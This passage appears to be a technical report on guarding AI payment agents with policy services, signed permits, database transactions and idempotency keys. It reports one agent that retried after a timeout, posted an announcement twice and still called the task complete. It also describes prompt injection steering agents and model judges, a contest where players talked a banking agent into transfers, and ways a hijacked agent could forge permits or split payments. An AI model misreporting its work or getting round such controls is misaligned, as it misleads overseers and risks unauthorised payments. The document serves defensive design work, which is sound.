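CrabTrap uses a language model to fill this gap. It first checks each request against fixed rules, which match patterns in the web address and can depend on the type of request. If no rule applies, the model reads the request and a policy written in ordinary language, then answers "allow" or "deny" with a reason. In one production use, operators had turned the common patterns into fixed rules, so fewer than 3% of requests reached the model. Delay, everyone's initial concern, was therefore not a problem.

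Brex also uses a model to draft the policy from a few days of the agent's past traffic. It reports that the drafts agreed with human judgement on the "vast majority" of requests held back for testing, but it doesn't give a figure or report how the drafts performed under attack. A policy based on past traffic could approve whatever the agent was already doing wrong. Brex found from its logs that its agents made many pointless requests, and it removed some of their tools as a result.

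The main objection to a model judge is that it reads text an attacker may have written. CrabTrap encodes each request so that its contents cannot pass for part of the judge's instructions, but the text can still mislead the judge, as the false bill misled the agent in *AutoDojo*. Brex's claim that the encoding prevents prompt injection therefore goes too far. The judge may also have to rule on a long request without seeing the end, because CrabTrap cuts the body at 16 kilobytes and warns the judge that the rest is missing. Brex calls the software experimental.

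Microsoft's design gives a model less control over the decision. A judge or classifier can add its assessment to the facts about a request, but the policy determines how that assessment is used. For payments, it is safest to let the judge make the outcome stricter but never more lenient. It could send a suspicious 900-euro invoice to a manager, but it could not approve a payment that the rules prohibit. In CrabTrap, the judge can allow anything the fixed rules do not cover, so an operator would need to add a rule denying all direct access to the bank.

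Progent has a model write the rules and leaves ordinary code to enforce them. The model reads the user's request and drafts a policy *P* for that task. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all tool calls that *P* allows, a revised policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. A solver, a program that can prove statements of this kind, checks the condition. In one example, a user asks a banking agent to pay Apple but does not give the account number. Once the agent has looked up the number from a trusted source, the policy narrows from payments to anyone to payments to that account. A malicious document may persuade the model to propose a wider policy, but the proposal has no effect until an approver accepts it.

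That approval matters a great deal with weaker models. In an earlier version of the Progent study, the model's changes took effect by default. On banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2.1% of cases when the open model Llama 3.3 70B wrote the initial rules and they stayed fixed, but in 31.9% when the same model could also update the rules as it read new data.

### What tests have measured

Uchibeke tested the Open Agent Passport in a public contest where players tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. The results, published in March 2026, cover 1,151 sessions and 4,437 authorisation decisions. Players succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) at the easiest of five levels and in none of 879 at the hardest, which carried a $5,000 bounty.

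The two levels had the same kind of check but different policies. The easy level's policy allowed any recipient and high amounts. In about a quarter of attempts at that level, the model made no transfer request, and the policy allowed 581 of the 586 requests it received. The hard level's policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars, so no transfer could have satisfied it. This confirms that persuading the model was not enough to get past the check, but it is not evidence that a policy loose enough for everyday business would have stopped these players. Uchibeke's later replay is a better test of that because the check let many legitimate payments through.

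Other reasons for caution are that players chose their own level and mostly relied on persuasion, with few technical attacks, and that Uchibeke founded the company that develops and operates the product. The measured delay is less open to dispute. Over 1,000 requests, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, not counting the network trip between the agent and the service. Running the check locally took 174 milliseconds, and neither delay would matter when processing an invoice.

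Progent's evaluation comes closer to everyday use, because AgentDojo contains ordinary tasks as well as attacks. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. When not under attack, the agent completed 76.3% of its ordinary tasks, down from 79.4% without Progent. Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who accepts every request to widen the policy, so a more attentive approver should do better. They left out two attacks that steer the agent towards one legitimate hotel over another, because rules about permitted actions cannot prevent them.

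Progent also makes tasks slower. In the earlier version of the study, a task took 13.25 seconds on average, including 4.50 seconds for the agent itself. Checking the rules took 0.002 seconds. Almost all the remaining time was spent by a model writing and updating the rules, so a company that writes its own payment rules would avoid most of the delay.

Other researchers have found a larger drop in completed tasks with Progent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reran an adapted version of Progent on AgentDojo, where 3.8% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a bigger drop in *AgentDyn*, where they built 60 tasks that an agent cannot plan in advance because it discovers some of the necessary steps only along the way. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of them without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. The model that wrote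 the policies had trouble choosing permissions among more than 30 tools, and its errors accumulated until the policies blocked nearly everything the agent needed. Some members of this team had also developed a competing defence, but it too prevented the agent from completing many tasks.

*NOMOS* (2026) tested a system that translates a company's written policy into fixed rules ahead of time. On one part of AgentDojo, the system stopped every attack but lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 8.3 percentage points. Two defences that only changed the model's prompt lowered performance less but still let about a third of attacks succeed.

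| Defence and test | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the defence | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo (Shi and colleagues) | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent on AgentDyn (Li and colleagues) | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |
| NOMOS on one part of AgentDojo (*NOMOS*) | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |

In all three tests, fixed rules stopped most of the benchmark attacks. Such rules block less legitimate work when somebody can predict what the agent will need to do. Li and colleagues use paying a bill as their example of a predictable task, since the agent reads a file and then sends the money. An agent that only pays invoices from registered suppliers should therefore lose little useful work to strict rules. If the company also asks it to chase missing documents, negotiate due dates and sort out disputed deliveries, the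 rules will be harder to write and will block more of its legitimate work.

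## Signed decisions

The tool proxy holds the 48,000 euro payment until two managers approve it. The executor must then verify that the policy service allowed the payment, and that the payment it is about to send is the one the managers approved. It checks both using the signed decision, or permit, which may pass through queues, gateways and even the agent before reaching the executor. The signature lets the executor detect any change made in transit.

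### Four signatures on one payment

Four parties can sign something about the invoice, and the results are easy to confuse.

| Signed object | Signer | What a valid signature proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent's runtime | This runtime asked for this payment | Whether anyone allowed it |
| Permit | The policy service | The policy service allowed this payment | Whether the payment took place |
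| Approval | A manager | Someone used the manager's key on this payment | Whether the manager read it, and whether policy allows it |
| Receipt | The executor | The executor reported this payment and its result | Whether the report is true |

None of these signatures proves that the company owes the money. If the supplier register contains a fraudster's account number, all four signatures can be valid and the fraudster still gets paid. Racioppi (2026) accepts the same limit in *Mandato*, a design for signed permissions for agents. Its constraints restrict what an agent is authorised to do but cannot supply judgement.

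A language model has no signing key, so the software around it signs the proposal. That signature is not evidence that the model's reasons are correct. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) treats the agent's explanation as a list of claims to compare with the server's own records. If the agent describes a payment as low-risk, the server ignores the label and looks up the risk itself. When an approval arrives, the server repeats the whole comparison with current facts before acting. *Faramesh* (2026) also keeps the agent's proposal separate from the canonical form of the action, and only the canonical form can receive a permit.

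The names add to the confusion between permits and receipts. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a format called Acta Signed Receipts. Its main type of receipt records the result of a policy check, such as "allow", "deny" or "require_approval", so an "allow" receipt is not evidence that the bank paid. Uchibeke's specification also puts the signature on the log entry that accompanies each decision.

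An executor should be wary of accepting such a record as a permit. Farley lets verifiers treat a receipt as proof of current permission, with a suggested age limit of 24 hours, but the format has no single-use number unless an implementer adds one. The receipt for a policy check also omits the call's arguments to protect privacy, so it could name `pay_supplier` without the amount or payee, unless the issuer includes an optional digest of the input.

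In *Beyond OAuth* (2026), each tool server signs what it returns, and the next server verifies those signatures before acting. For example, the supplier register could sign the account number it supplies, and the payment service could refuse any number without that signature. A misled agent could then not substitute a number from an email.

### A permit for the invoice

The proxy takes the checked arguments, adds the account number from the supplier register and writes the payment in canonical form. Farley uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard that sorts the field names and removes spaces. Under that scheme the payment becomes one line of text:

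```
{"account":"DE89370400440532013000","amount_cents":4800000,"currency":"EUR","function":"pay_supplier","invoice":"2026-0917","supplier":"S-118"}
```

The proxy computes the digest *h* = SHA-256(payment), and both managers sign *h*. The policy service checks their signatures and fills in the permit:

```
decision:  permit
action:    h
agent:     payments-agent
audience:  payment-executor
policy:    digest of the policy version applied
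expires:   14:05 UTC, 7 October 2026
id:        a random number, never used before
```

It then puts the permit itself into canonical form, *C*(permit), and computes the signature *s* = Sign(private key, *C*(permit)). The signature therefore covers every field as well as the digest.

Each field in a permit prevents a particular kind of reuse. If the permit does not name the agent, another agent can use it. If it does not identify the request, someone can attach it to a different payment. If it does not identify the policy, a permit issued under last year's limits looks the same as one issued under today's. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) works through these omissions for a different kind of evidence, but the same reasoning applies to permits.

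A policy name such as "payments v7" is a weak identifier because somebody could edit the file and keep the name. Farley instead hashes each policy file separately, lists the names and hashes in a fixed order, and hashes the list to produce a digest. Joining the files before hashing would be simpler but ambiguous, because two files containing "ab" and "c" give the same text as two containing "a" and "bc". If the company publishes the files, an outsider can recompute the digest and confirm which policy it refers to.

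### What the executor checks

Before paying, the executor goes through the permit in this order:

1. **Key.** It takes the policy service's public key from its own configuration, never from the permit. Farley considers an enclosed key worse than no signature, because a forger can enclose a key of their own and the reader gains false confidence.
2. **Signature.** It puts the permit into canonical form and verifies the signature with that key.
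3. **Audience.** It confirms that the permit names this executor.
4. **Expiry.** It confirms that the permit has not expired and that the policy digest matches the policy now in force.
5. **Digest.** It puts the payment it is about to send into canonical form, computes the digest again and compares it with *h*.

The executor refuses the payment if any check fails. In the last step, it must compute the digest from the actual payment. If it compared *h* to a digest sent with the request, an attacker could change the payment but neither digest, and the check would still pass.

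| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent raises the amount to 84,000 euros | The digest check fails |
| The agent replaces the payee's account number | The digest check fails |
| The agent also writes the new digest into the permit | The signature check fails |
| The agent signs the altered permit with its own key | The signature check fails, because the executor uses the key it already has |
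| Someone put a false account number in the register before the managers signed | Every check passes |

An unaltered permit would also pass all five checks if it were presented a second time, so the executor must record the identifier of each permit it accepts (see "Between the check and the execution").

That record does not make up for a missing audience. Suppose the company has two subsidiaries, each with its own executor, and both executors trust the same policy service. If permits name no audience, one permit for 48,000 euros works at both, and each executor pays once because neither has seen the identifier before. Standards for similar messages already include an audience field. The OpenID Foundation's *OAuth JARM* (2025) defines a format for signed replies from servers that grant applications access to accounts, and its example reply gives the issuer, audience and expiry time.

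### When two programs write the same payment differently

This works only if the proxy and the executor produce identical bytes for the same payment. If one writes the amount as the number 4800000 and the other as the text "4800000", the digests differ and the executor refuses a legitimate payment. The same happens if one program writes an empty field as "null" and the other leaves it out. Farley's format has a built-in mismatch of this kind because two layouts are in circulation and issuers sign different bytes for each. A verifier that applies one layout's rule to the other rejects genuine receipts.

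These failures delay suppliers but do not lose money. It is far more dangerous when two programs accept the same bytes and read them differently. A request could contain the amount twice:

```
{"amount_cents":90000,"amount_cents":4800000}
```

When a JSON object repeats a key, some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. If a payment request gives two amounts this way, the policy service may read 900 euros and allow the payment automatically, while the executor reads 48,000 euros. If both programs hash the original text, the digests match and the larger payment goes out without human approval.

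Large numbers carry a similar risk. Many programs store numbers in a format with about 16 significant digits, so the invoice numbers 12345678901234567 and 12345678901234568 become the same value. A permit for one invoice would then cover the other. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale) advises implementers to make field names unique and keep numbers within this precision. The proxy should reject requests that break either rule, and identifiers are safer as text. The executor should also build the bank order from the same canonical bytes it hashes, so that no second copy exists for another program to interpret.

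A messaging service may recompress a record stored as an image, which changes the file's bytes and invalidates an ordinary signature over it, even though the picture looks the same. Kodathala puts the signed data in a QR code, which remains readable after recompression.

### Who can produce a signature

If the policy service protects its permits with a shared-key code instead of a public-key signature, the executor can forge them. The executor already has the bank credential and can pay without a permit, so a forged permit would only help it cover up an unauthorised payment afterwards. If several executors share one key, though, any of them could also forge permits for the rest.

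A shared key is adequate when one team runs both components, each executor has its own key, and no outsider will need to verify the record. The company should use public-key signatures for payments that a supplier, auditor or court may question.

Neither method helps if the agent can use the signing key. If the policy service runs on the agent's machine and keeps its private key in a file the agent can read, a hijacked agent can sign a permit for any payment, and the executor will accept it. The agent does not need to read the key if the signing program signs any text it receives. The signing program must therefore make the decision itself, using facts the agent cannot change.

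The list of trusted public keys needs the same protection. Farley recommends that issuers publish their keys at a fixed web address, but an agent with permission to edit that website could add its own key. The section "What still has to be trusted" covers how to store and protect keys.

### Asking online or carrying a permit

The executor can also do without a permit and ask the policy service just before paying. The Authorization API, from the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group, standardises the question and answer. As Jordan (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, reports, the foundation's members approved it in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions. For the invoice, the executor could send this request:

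```
{
  "subject":  {"type": "agent", "id": "payments-agent"},
  "action":   {"name": "pay_supplier"},
  "resource": {"type": "invoice", "id": "2026-0917"},
  "context":  {"amount_cents": 4800000, "currency": "EUR"}
}
```

If the policy allows the payment, the whole reply can be `{"decision": true}`. This has no digest, audience or expiry time, so it is meaningful only as the answer to that request on that connection. Gazitt and colleagues require a secure connection and make signing optional. They recommend signatures particularly where there are proxies or gateways between the two sides, because encryption protects each connection separately. But a signature over `{"decision": true}` alone would fit any request, including one about a different payment, so a signed reply should include a digest of the request.

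The specification also assumes that the policy service trusts the facts it receives, since the same component requests the decision and enforces it. That is reasonable when the executor makes the request, but not when the request comes from a hook inside the agent's own program, which an attacker may control.

An online answer reflects the policy at the moment of payment, but it requires the policy service to be available. A permit still works during an outage, can pass through untrusted components, and can be verified later by an auditor, but it may go out of date before it expires. For the 48,000 euro invoice, the company can get most of the benefits of both by having the policy service re-evaluate the payment after the second approval and issue a permit that lasts a few minutes.

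An AuthZEN answer can only be true or false, so it cannot directly express that two managers must approve first. In June 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced a working-group draft for such cases, the Access Request and Approval Profile. In its example, an agent attempts a vendor payment above a threshold. The policy service refuses for now and lists what is missing, a manager approves, and the service decides again. The approval is one input to that second decision and does not release the money by itself. A companion draft covers tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

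*AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance* (Gazitt, 2026) connects the two approaches by using an AuthZEN answer to decide whether a server should issue an access token. It is one person's proposal and expires in February 2027 unless Gazitt renews it.

### Passing work to another agent

A payments agent may hand part of its work to another agent, such as one that settles small invoices. The second agent needs some of the first one's authority, and it should be impossible to expand that authority during the handoff.

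Macaroons, a token design from 2014, achieve this with a chain of shared-key codes. The service that issues a macaroon holds a key *k* and computes a first tag from the token's identifier. Each condition that anyone adds produces a new tag from the previous one:

*t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)
*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "supplier S-118 only")
*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "at most 1,000 euros")

The first agent passes on only the identifier, the conditions and *t*₂. The second agent can add another condition by computing *t*₃, but it cannot remove the 1,000 euro limit, because that would require *t*₁, which it cannot work out from *t*₂. The service recomputes the chain from *k* and checks every condition. As with any shared-key code, whoever can check a macaroon can also create one.

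Racioppi gets a similar effect with public-key signatures in Mandato, published in August 2026. A mandate is a standing permission, which covers a range of future actions, whereas the permit for the invoice covers one payment. Each grant in a mandate names a tool, limits its arguments and assigns one of three levels of oversight: "auto", "confirm" or "forbid". It can also set a quota, such as a total amount for the period. An agent may issue a sub-mandate to another agent only if

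Σ′ ⊆ Σ, Γ′ ⊇ Γ and *V*′ ⊆ *V*

which means that the sub-mandate grants nothing new (Σ), keeps every condition (Γ) and stays within the original period (*V*). "Confirm" can never become "auto". The proxy verifies every signature and every narrowing step in the chain.

Under Racioppi's decision rule, a call goes ahead if any matching grant is marked "auto", even when another matching grant requires confirmation, so the invoice company would have to write ranges that do not overlap. The "confirm" level also does not distinguish between one approver and two.

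Racioppi says that the system is still under construction, and reports no empirical results. The paper sets targets for later tests. For example, the added delay should be at most 5% of a tool's median running time in 95% of automatic decisions. One open question is how quotas should work when an agent delegates.

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, also from August, offer an answer to that question as part of a general method for combining restrictions. When agent *i* calls agent *j*, the call gets these tools *T*, this budget *B* and this approval requirement *H*:

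*T* = *T*ᵢ ∩ *T*ⱼ, *B* = min(*B*ᵢ, *B*ⱼ), *H* = *H*ᵢ ∨ *H*ⱼ

When one agent delegates to another, the second agent can use only tools that both may use, is limited to the smaller of their budgets, and needs approval if either agent would. A lemma based on the last rule shows that delegation cannot remove an approval requirement. The value of *H* for a chain of calls is 1 if any agent in the chain requires approval, so adding agents can never change it from 1 to 0. The procedure checks *H* before it allows the action. A payments agent therefore cannot avoid needing the managers' approval by passing the invoice to a helper with looser rules.

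Taking the minimum does not stop an agent with 50,000 euros left from calling three helpers at once and giving each of them 50,000. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also require that the amounts reserved for all the helpers, plus whatever the agent keeps, add up to no more than the agent had. The system must make each reservation in a single step so that two helpers cannot claim the same money.

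*H* is only a yes or a no, so combining a one-approver rule with a two-approver rule gives "approval required" and loses the number. A company could store the number of approvers instead and take the larger one, and the same proof would hold. The lemma also depends on the system having the right facts, which Tripathi and colleagues express as a bound:

Pr(unsafe action allowed) ≤ Pr(facts wrong) + Pr(unsafe action allowed | facts right)

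The algebra addresses only the last term. If someone has labelled a payment tool as read-only, even correctly applied rules will treat it as read-only. In their own evaluation, the system intervened on 94.8% of events that violated policy, missing about one in twenty, while agents completed 86.9% of tasks. The lemma also assumes that the approval is genuine, which a signed approval has to establish.

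Narrowing an agent's authority does not by itself check how the agent uses it. Kodathala makes this point about the Agent Identity Protocol, whose tokens carry identity and narrowed authority between agents but do not include a policy on the arguments of outgoing calls. An agent with a correctly narrowed token for supplier payments could still pay the wrong supplier.

Two proposals for standard formats have appeared as Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months unless revised. *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) adapts a method that networks use to prove they may announce routes on the internet. When an agent's session starts, a signed envelope fixes what the agent may do. Each delegation can only narrow those permissions, and a process outside the agent enforces them and issues receipts. Michalak last revised the draft in April 2026, and it expired in October.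 Farley's draft on signed receipts reached its third revision in August and expires on 2 March 2027. Both are individual submissions that no standards body has endorsed, so a company that adopts either format should expect to change it.

### Proving compliance without showing the data

With an ordinary permit, the executor has to trust that the policy service checked the payment correctly. A zero-knowledge proof can let the executor verify that the payment meets the policy without learning anything else. This could be useful if the company paid through an outside provider and wanted to keep its managers' limits or its remaining budget private.

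Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández describe such a proof for agents. The verifier receives a public statement

*x* = (*id*, *h*_q, *h*_c, *pid*, *n*, *t*)

containing the agent's identifier, digests of the request and its context, the policy version, a single-use number and a time. The agent keeps the request, the context and the attributes that the policy examines. It then proves that these match the digests and satisfy the policy.

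Their prototype took an average of 352 milliseconds to create a proof and 309 to check it, including the time to start the program, over 20 runs with one small policy. It leaves out the context and does not put the policy version in the public statement. Nobody outside the project has audited it. Changing the policy requires rebuilding the proof system's program.

A hostile agent is a bigger problem, because the agent creates the proof and supplies the private attributes, and the published conditions do not require anyone to have certified those attributes. A hijacked agent could claim a spending limit of 50,000 euros and truthfully prove that 48,000 is below it. To prevent this, the proof would also have to show that the company had signed the limit. The provider still needs the payee and the amount to make the payment, so only the remaining data can stay hidden. In the invoice example,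 the policy service and the executor belong to the same company, so an ordinary signature is enough, and it is faster and has fewer ways to fail.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that a valid proof covers the request the verifier examined and cannot guarantee that the same request runs afterwards. The executor can remove much of that risk by recomputing the digest from the outgoing payment, but this check does not help if the facts that justified the payment change while the payment stays the same.

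## Between the check and the execution

A permit records a decision made at one moment, and the executor acts on it later. Suppose the policy service issues the permit for the 48,000 euro invoice at 14:00 and the executor receives it at 14:04. The signature verifies and the digest matches, but paying could still be wrong. The executor may have used the permit already, the permit may be too old, or the facts behind it may have changed. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. (Some agent frameworks also let the arguments change after approval, which the next section covers.)

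### Two correct permits that overspend

The gap between the check and the execution can cause a loss even without an attacker. Suppose a department has 100,000 euros left in its budget and receives two invoices for 60,000 euros each. Two managers approve each payment, and the policy allows a payment only if the budget covers it. If both payments are checked before either is executed, both pass and the department overspends by 20,000 euros.

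| Time | What happens | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The policy service reads 100,000 and issues a permit for the first invoice | 100,000 |
| 14:01 | The policy service reads 100,000 and issues a permit for the second | 100,000 |
| 14:02 | The executor pays the first invoice | 40,000 |
| 14:03 | The executor pays the second invoice | −20,000 |

Both permits were correct when the policy service issued them. If the executor had checked the budget again just before paying, it would have stopped the second payment. But if two copies of the executor handle the invoices at the same time, both can read 100,000 before either records its payment.

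Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, proves a general version of this. In what Fernandez calls a split system, deciding on an action *a* and carrying it out are separate steps, so something else can happen between them:

*s* → decide(*a*) → other event → *s*\* → execute(*a*)

The policy allows action *a* in state *s*, but the action takes effect in state *s*\*, where the policy would have refused it. A more detailed policy does not help, because the system still applies it to *s*. A recheck before execution shortens the gap but does not close it. The decision and the change of state have to be one indivisible step, which a database transaction or a lock held from the check to the action can achieve. Likewise, when a manager approves a waiting payment, the system has to apply the policy to the current state in the same step as it makes the payment.

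The proof assumes that other events can happen at any time and that the system cannot delay them. The conclusion then follows almost directly from the definitions, so the paper is most useful as a test for designs. Fernandez classifies the policy engines Open Policy Agent and Cedar as split because they normally return an answer that other software acts on. They can still supply the decision inside a larger indivisible step.

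Agents also create such gaps when they read something with one tool call and act on it with another. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposed three defences, one of which merges the two calls into one tool. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the three defences together reduced the share of runs with this flaw from 12% to 8% on a set of 66 tasks. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes an even shorter gap in agents that use a web browser, where the page changes between the agent choosing a button and clicking it. Changing the agent leaves most of the problem unsolved, so the executor has to handle it.

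### Putting the checks in one transaction

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that the database either completes in full or discards. The executor can use one to admit a payment, while other payments wait their turn:

```
begin transaction, and make other payments wait
    refuse   if the permit has expired
    refuse   if the permit's id is in the list of used ids
    refuse   if the policy or the supplier's record has changed
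    refuse   if spent + reserved + amount is above the budget
    add the id to the list of used ids
    add the amount to reserved
    save the bank order
commit
send the order to the bank
```

In the example, the first payment reserves 60,000 euros. For the second, the sum is 0 + 60,000 + 60,000 = 120,000, which is above 100,000, so the executor refuses it.

*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a working gate of this kind. It marks a single-use pass as used, updates any spending limits and records the admission in one transaction, and only then releases the request. When eight processes presented the same pass at once, the gate admitted one. When eight processes presented different passes against a shared limit of three, it admitted three. Wang ran each test once, so the results show that the mechanism can work but give little evidence of how often it might fail.

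A random identifier in the permit does not by itself prevent a second use, because two executors can both accept it unless they share a record of used identifiers. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a record in a conformance profile, a set of requirements for testing implementations. Under this profile, a grant of authority starts as "issued" and ends as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", after which it can never be used again. If a manager revokes a grant while the executor is redeeming it, whichever change reaches the shared record first takes effect.

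The test program, which handles one kind of financial transfer, gave the expected result in all 34 fixed cases and all 15 checks of the grant's life cycle. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to redeem the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. All 100 races between revoking and redeeming a grant ended in a valid state. The tests used a store in the program's own memory and simulated the transfer under the same lock, so they do not cover networks, crashes or a real bank.

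The shared record also has to be the only one. Wang points out that two regions with separate databases would each accept a copy of the same permit. Restoring an old backup could also allow permits to be reused, because it erases the record of every permit used since the backup was made.

A short expiry limits the time in which the facts can change, but they can still change before it runs out. The executor must also read the clock at the right moment. An earlier version of Wang's gate read it before waiting for the database, so the gate could accept a pass that had expired during the wait. A test exposed the flaw, and Wang corrected it and repeated the cloud and crash experiments.

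The permit can include a fingerprint of the facts the policy service checked, which the executor compares with the current facts to detect changes. Wu and colleagues require the policy versions, evidence and context to match exactly, so even a new policy that would still allow the payment invalidates the permit. This is safe, but it can block legitimate payments. If the fingerprint included a department's remaining budget, each payment would invalidate all the department's other waiting permits. It makes more sense to fingerprint the supplier's record and check separately that the remaining budget covers the payment.

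When Wang removed such checks from a policy, it allowed 240 of 1,360 test requests that it should have refused. The complete policy allowed none, though Wang wrote both the requests and the expected answers. The comparison also depends on the accuracy of the executor's copy of the facts. If the supplier register now lists an account as blocked but the executor still has last week's copy, the fingerprints match and the payment goes ahead.

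The company must also decide when to reserve money. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, the policy engine reserves the amount in the same step as the budget check and counts earlier reservations against the daily, weekly and monthly limits. Reserving this early keeps managers from approving payments the budget cannot cover. However, a hijacked agent could tie up the whole budget with requests that nobody will approve, so reservations need an expiry too.

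A reservation system should also reject negative amounts. *Concordat* (2026), a software library that divides an agent's budget among its helpers, accepted them in an early version, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving a helper a negative amount. The next version fixed this.

### Limits on totals

The budget check does not stop an agent from splitting the 48,000 euro invoice into 48 automatic payments of 1,000 euros, because the total still fits the budget. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives a smaller example, with limits of $100 per purchase and $250 per day. Three purchases can each stay within the $100 limit but together exceed the daily limit, and only a running total reveals the violation.

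The company can apply its approval thresholds to each supplier's total over the past 30 days, including reservations and the new payment. The first of the 48 payments would then go through automatically, the next 24 would each need one approver, and the last 23 would each need two. The executor must update this total in the same transaction as the budget. Otherwise, two payments could both be checked against the old total.

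This rule makes more work for the approvers. If a supplier sends a 600 euro invoice every week, every invoice after the first would need approval, so the company might set a higher limit for regular suppliers. An attacker could still get around the rule by spreading payments over several suppliers or waiting for the 30 days to pass. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, adds that colluding agents can split spending among their identities while each stays within its own rules.

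A combined limit across all agents and suppliers caps the damage in these cases, and it also helps when nobody is attacking. In an example from *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), fifty purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company accepts a combined exposure of $250,000 a day. On most days, the agents stay well below that. When one event prompts many of them to buy at once, checks on individual orders let them exceed the combined limit by a factor of 2.4, while a shared budget keeps them within it.

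### When the executor crashes

The transaction ends before the bank receives the order. If the executor crashes around that time, it may restart with a saved order and no confirmation. Its records look the same whether the order never left or the bank has already paid.

Under at-most-once execution, it never sends an order again. Under at-least-once execution, it keeps sending the order until the bank confirms it. Each is wrong in one of the two cases:

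| Method | The order never reached the bank | The bank had already paid |
|---|---|---|
| At most once | The supplier gets nothing | One payment |
| At least once | One payment | Two payments |
| At least once, with an idempotency key | One payment | One payment |

An idempotency key is an identifier that the executor sends with every attempt at the same payment. If the bank supports such keys and has already handled this one, it does not pay again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key by hashing the details of the action:

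*k* = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time period)

The executor has to save this key with the order. If it recomputes the key after a restart, the time period may have changed, in which case the bank will treat the retry as a new payment. A key made from the permit's identifier causes a similar problem when the first permit expires and the policy service issues another. For the 48,000 euro payment, the supplier and invoice numbers are a better basis for the key because they stay the same across retries. Services may delete keys after a time, so the executor has to account for how long the bank keeps them.

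Without an idempotency key, the executor can ask the bank whether the payment exists before sending it again, but the first order may still be on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) deliberately caused this kind of failure while agents were using tools. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement and received a timeout. It listed the recent posts, then published again. The first attempt went through late, so the announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported the task as completed. In another run, the same model attached an idempotency key, and a retry after a timeout produced only one post.

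Retries are safer in the executor than in the agent. An agent that receives a timeout may propose the payment again. The policy service would then issue a new permit with an unused identifier, so the executor's list of used permits would not catch the duplicate. The company also needs a rule that allows only one payment per supplier and invoice number, unless someone has approved instalments.

Wang simulated a crash by stopping the program after the gate had admitted a request but before it went out. The gate refused to admit the same pass again, because the database still listed it as used. The test software then found the saved request and delivered it. This is correct for a payment, since recovery should complete the admitted order without asking for new permission to spend.

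In Wang's test, a separate test program carried out the recovery within the pass's five-minute lifetime. The service rejects expired passes even on a retry, and Wang has not built a procedure for later recovery. A production system would usually have an outbox, a table of saved orders that a background program keeps delivering until the recipient confirms them. An outbox gives at-least-once execution, so it still needs the idempotency key.

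If a bank supports neither keys nor reliable searches, at-most-once execution is the better choice for large payments. The finance team can check the bank statement and resend a missing payment, but recovering a duplicate depends on the supplier's cooperation.

### Getting the permit early

The company could shorten the final step by obtaining permits in advance. Wang measured this on Microsoft's Azure cloud with 4,800 file writes, all of which succeeded. For half of them, the program requested a permit when it was ready to write. For the other half, it first obtained permits for a whole batch. The final step in this table runs from when a worker picks up the job until the gate releases it. The table shows the time within which 95% of jobs finished that step, and the average time for the whole job.

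| Workers | Final step, pass on demand | Final step, pass in advance | Whole job, pass on demand | Whole job, pass in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 11 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45 ms | 10 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334 ms | 10 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

Early permits made the final step faster but the whole job slower, because each request had to wait for the rest of its batch. Supplier payments would gain nothing from them, since managers take far longer than a third of a second to approve them. Early permits would also leave more time for the facts to change. The gate's complete check, including the database write, typically took about 7 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to leave it out.

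### A bank that cannot join the transaction

A bank accepts a customer's orders but does not let the customer include the bank's systems in a database transaction. Fernandez's model does not cover this case, because in it the decision and the change of state both happen inside one system. In the invoice example, the theorem applies to the company's budget and list of used permits, which the executor can lock, but not to the bank account, which the executor cannot lock and where a direct debit may arrive at any time.

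Wu and colleagues go further, requiring the final check, the consumption of the grant and the action's outside effect to form one step. If that is impossible, the executor must refuse the action. They also assume that the executor carries out exactly the action in the grant. Taken literally, their profile rules out payment through an ordinary bank. A company could meet it by treating the entry in its own outbox as the effect, but the profile would then guarantee nothing about delivery.

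Wang does not include the external service in the transaction and relies on it to handle repeated requests safely. Azure storage can do this because it can refuse to create a file that already exists, and the program can read the file back to check its contents. Wang does not claim that the same recovery works for payments or email. A payments team would need to find out how its own bank handles a repeated order, preferably by testing.

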